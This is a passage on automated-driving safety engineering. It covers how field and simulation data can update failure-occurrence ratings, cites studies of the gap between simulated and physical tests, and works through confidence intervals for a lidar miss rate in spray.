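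Like BMW's engineers, a team can take exposure data from older cars but has to measure detection again. Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty Aware Data Driven Precautionary Safety for Automated Driving Systems*, use field data from earlier versions to update a car's permitted speed. They estimate how often an adverse event arises and how often perception fails, using statistical confidence limits to allow for uncertainty. They then choose the highest speed at which the safety claim still holds.

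If a fleet has driven 1,000 hours without meeting a certain hazard, the hazard could still arise as often as once every 333 hours, at 95% confidence. After 10,000 hours without the hazard, that limit falls to once every 3,333 hours. The car can then meet the same safety target with ten times the failure probability per encounter, which may allow a higher speed. The team would need new exposure data if an update changed how the car drives, for example by making it follow other vehicles more closely.

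### Repeating simulated tests with a real car

A simulator can miss failures that occur in reality, or produce failures that do not. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, call these false confidence and false alarms. Of the 235 studies they reviewed, 76% aimed to reduce the gap between simulation and reality. They warn that making a simulator more realistic does not by itself show that simulated and physical tests give the same verdict.

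Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) made an early direct comparison of simulated and track tests in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*. They built a digital copy of a Californian test track and simulated a car turning right as a pedestrian crosses, hesitates and walks on. They counted a run as unsafe if the car's centre came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian. About 2% of the 1,294 simulated cases were unsafe. They then repeated seven of these cases, two unsafe and five safe, on the track with a real car and a dummy pedestrian.

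| Result in simulation | Track runs | Unsafe on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 8 | 5, including one collision |
| Safe | 15 | 1 |

The simulator was clearly useful for choosing which tests to run. But with so few runs, the true share of simulated failures that recur in physical tests could be between about a quarter and nine-tenths, and the share of simulated passes that fail could be as high as a third. In the one physical test that failed after passing in simulation, the car came within 1.94 metres of the pedestrian, compared with 5.85 metres in the simulation. Some of the differences between simulated and physical results came from the test equipment, since staff had to start the dummy by hand when a timer ran out.

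A failure that recurs may also have a different cause each time. In one run of the first unsafe case, the driving software did not detect the pedestrian for at least a second, and the car hit the dummy. In another run, it detected the pedestrian but planned badly. An FMEA team should therefore check the logs of each real failure before recording its cause.

*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) reports a newer experiment with much worse agreement. The experiment used a small model car on indoor courses with obstacles to test two kinds of driving software. An end-to-end network turned camera images directly into driving commands, while a modular system found obstacles with lidar and then planned a path. In a third test set-up, mixed reality, the real car drove while a computer added virtual objects to its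 real sensor data. The table shows how many runs ended in a collision or a lane departure.

| Course | Software | Simulation | Real car | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | End-to-end | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Easy | Modular | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Hard | End-to-end | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Hard | Modular | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| New room | End-to-end | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
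| New room | Modular | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

None of the five simulated failures recurred on the real car. The real car failed in 7 of 24 runs in the settings where every simulated run had passed. A team that took its occurrence ratings from this simulator would have missed two real problems and fixed one that did not exist.

For the modular software, Lambertenghi and colleagues traced the difference to perception. When they gave the planning software the true positions of the obstacles, the real car completed all eight runs on the hard course. The simulator had supplied almost ideal sensor data, so the perception errors did not appear in simulation. One way to add such errors to a simulation is to use perception error models fitted to recordings.

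Mixed reality matched the real car's failure count in every setting, which is encouraging for tests too dangerous to run with real obstacles. But the counts are small and come from a model car. A full-size car with a better simulator might show closer agreement between simulated and real results.

*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) tries to remove false alarms by counting a failure as valid only if it occurs in three different simulators. This rule might have eliminated the five simulated failures on the hard course. It does not reduce false confidence, however, and all three simulators may lack realistic spray. Engineers interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of several companies, judge a simulator by how well it suits its purpose. They find lighting, shadows and sensor behaviour especially costly or difficult to reproduce. A simulator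 could therefore be adequate for testing how a car plans around a known obstacle but not for estimating how often its lidar misses one.

### When a measured rate may replace an expert's rating

The costs of the two kinds of error differ. A false alarm wastes engineers' time, while false confidence can injure someone, so a team should demand stronger evidence to lower an occurrence rating than to raise it. A measured rate may replace the expert's rating in either direction if it meets these conditions:

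- **Complete counts.** The team has recorded every failure, or reviewed a random sample of cases in full, and knows how many chances to fail there were.
- **The same system.** The model, threshold and sensors are those now in use, or the team has rerun the new version on the old recordings.
- **The same conditions.** The rate applies to a stated triggering condition, and recent field data show how often the system meets that condition.
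- **Enough cases.** The whole confidence interval falls within one step of the rating scale.
- **A physical check.** If the rate comes from simulation, the team has repeated a sample of both passes and failures with the real system.
- **A trigger for review.** The team has decided in advance which changes will make it measure again, such as a software update, a rise in missing inputs or an alarm from a sequential test on failure reports.

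Suppose the lidar detector misses 24 of 200 vehicles in spray. The miss rate is 12%, but the 95% interval runs from about 8% to 17%. If the rating scale changes at 10%, the team should use the higher rating for now. If the rate stayed at 12%, the team would need data on about 1,000 vehicles in spray for the interval to exclude 10%.
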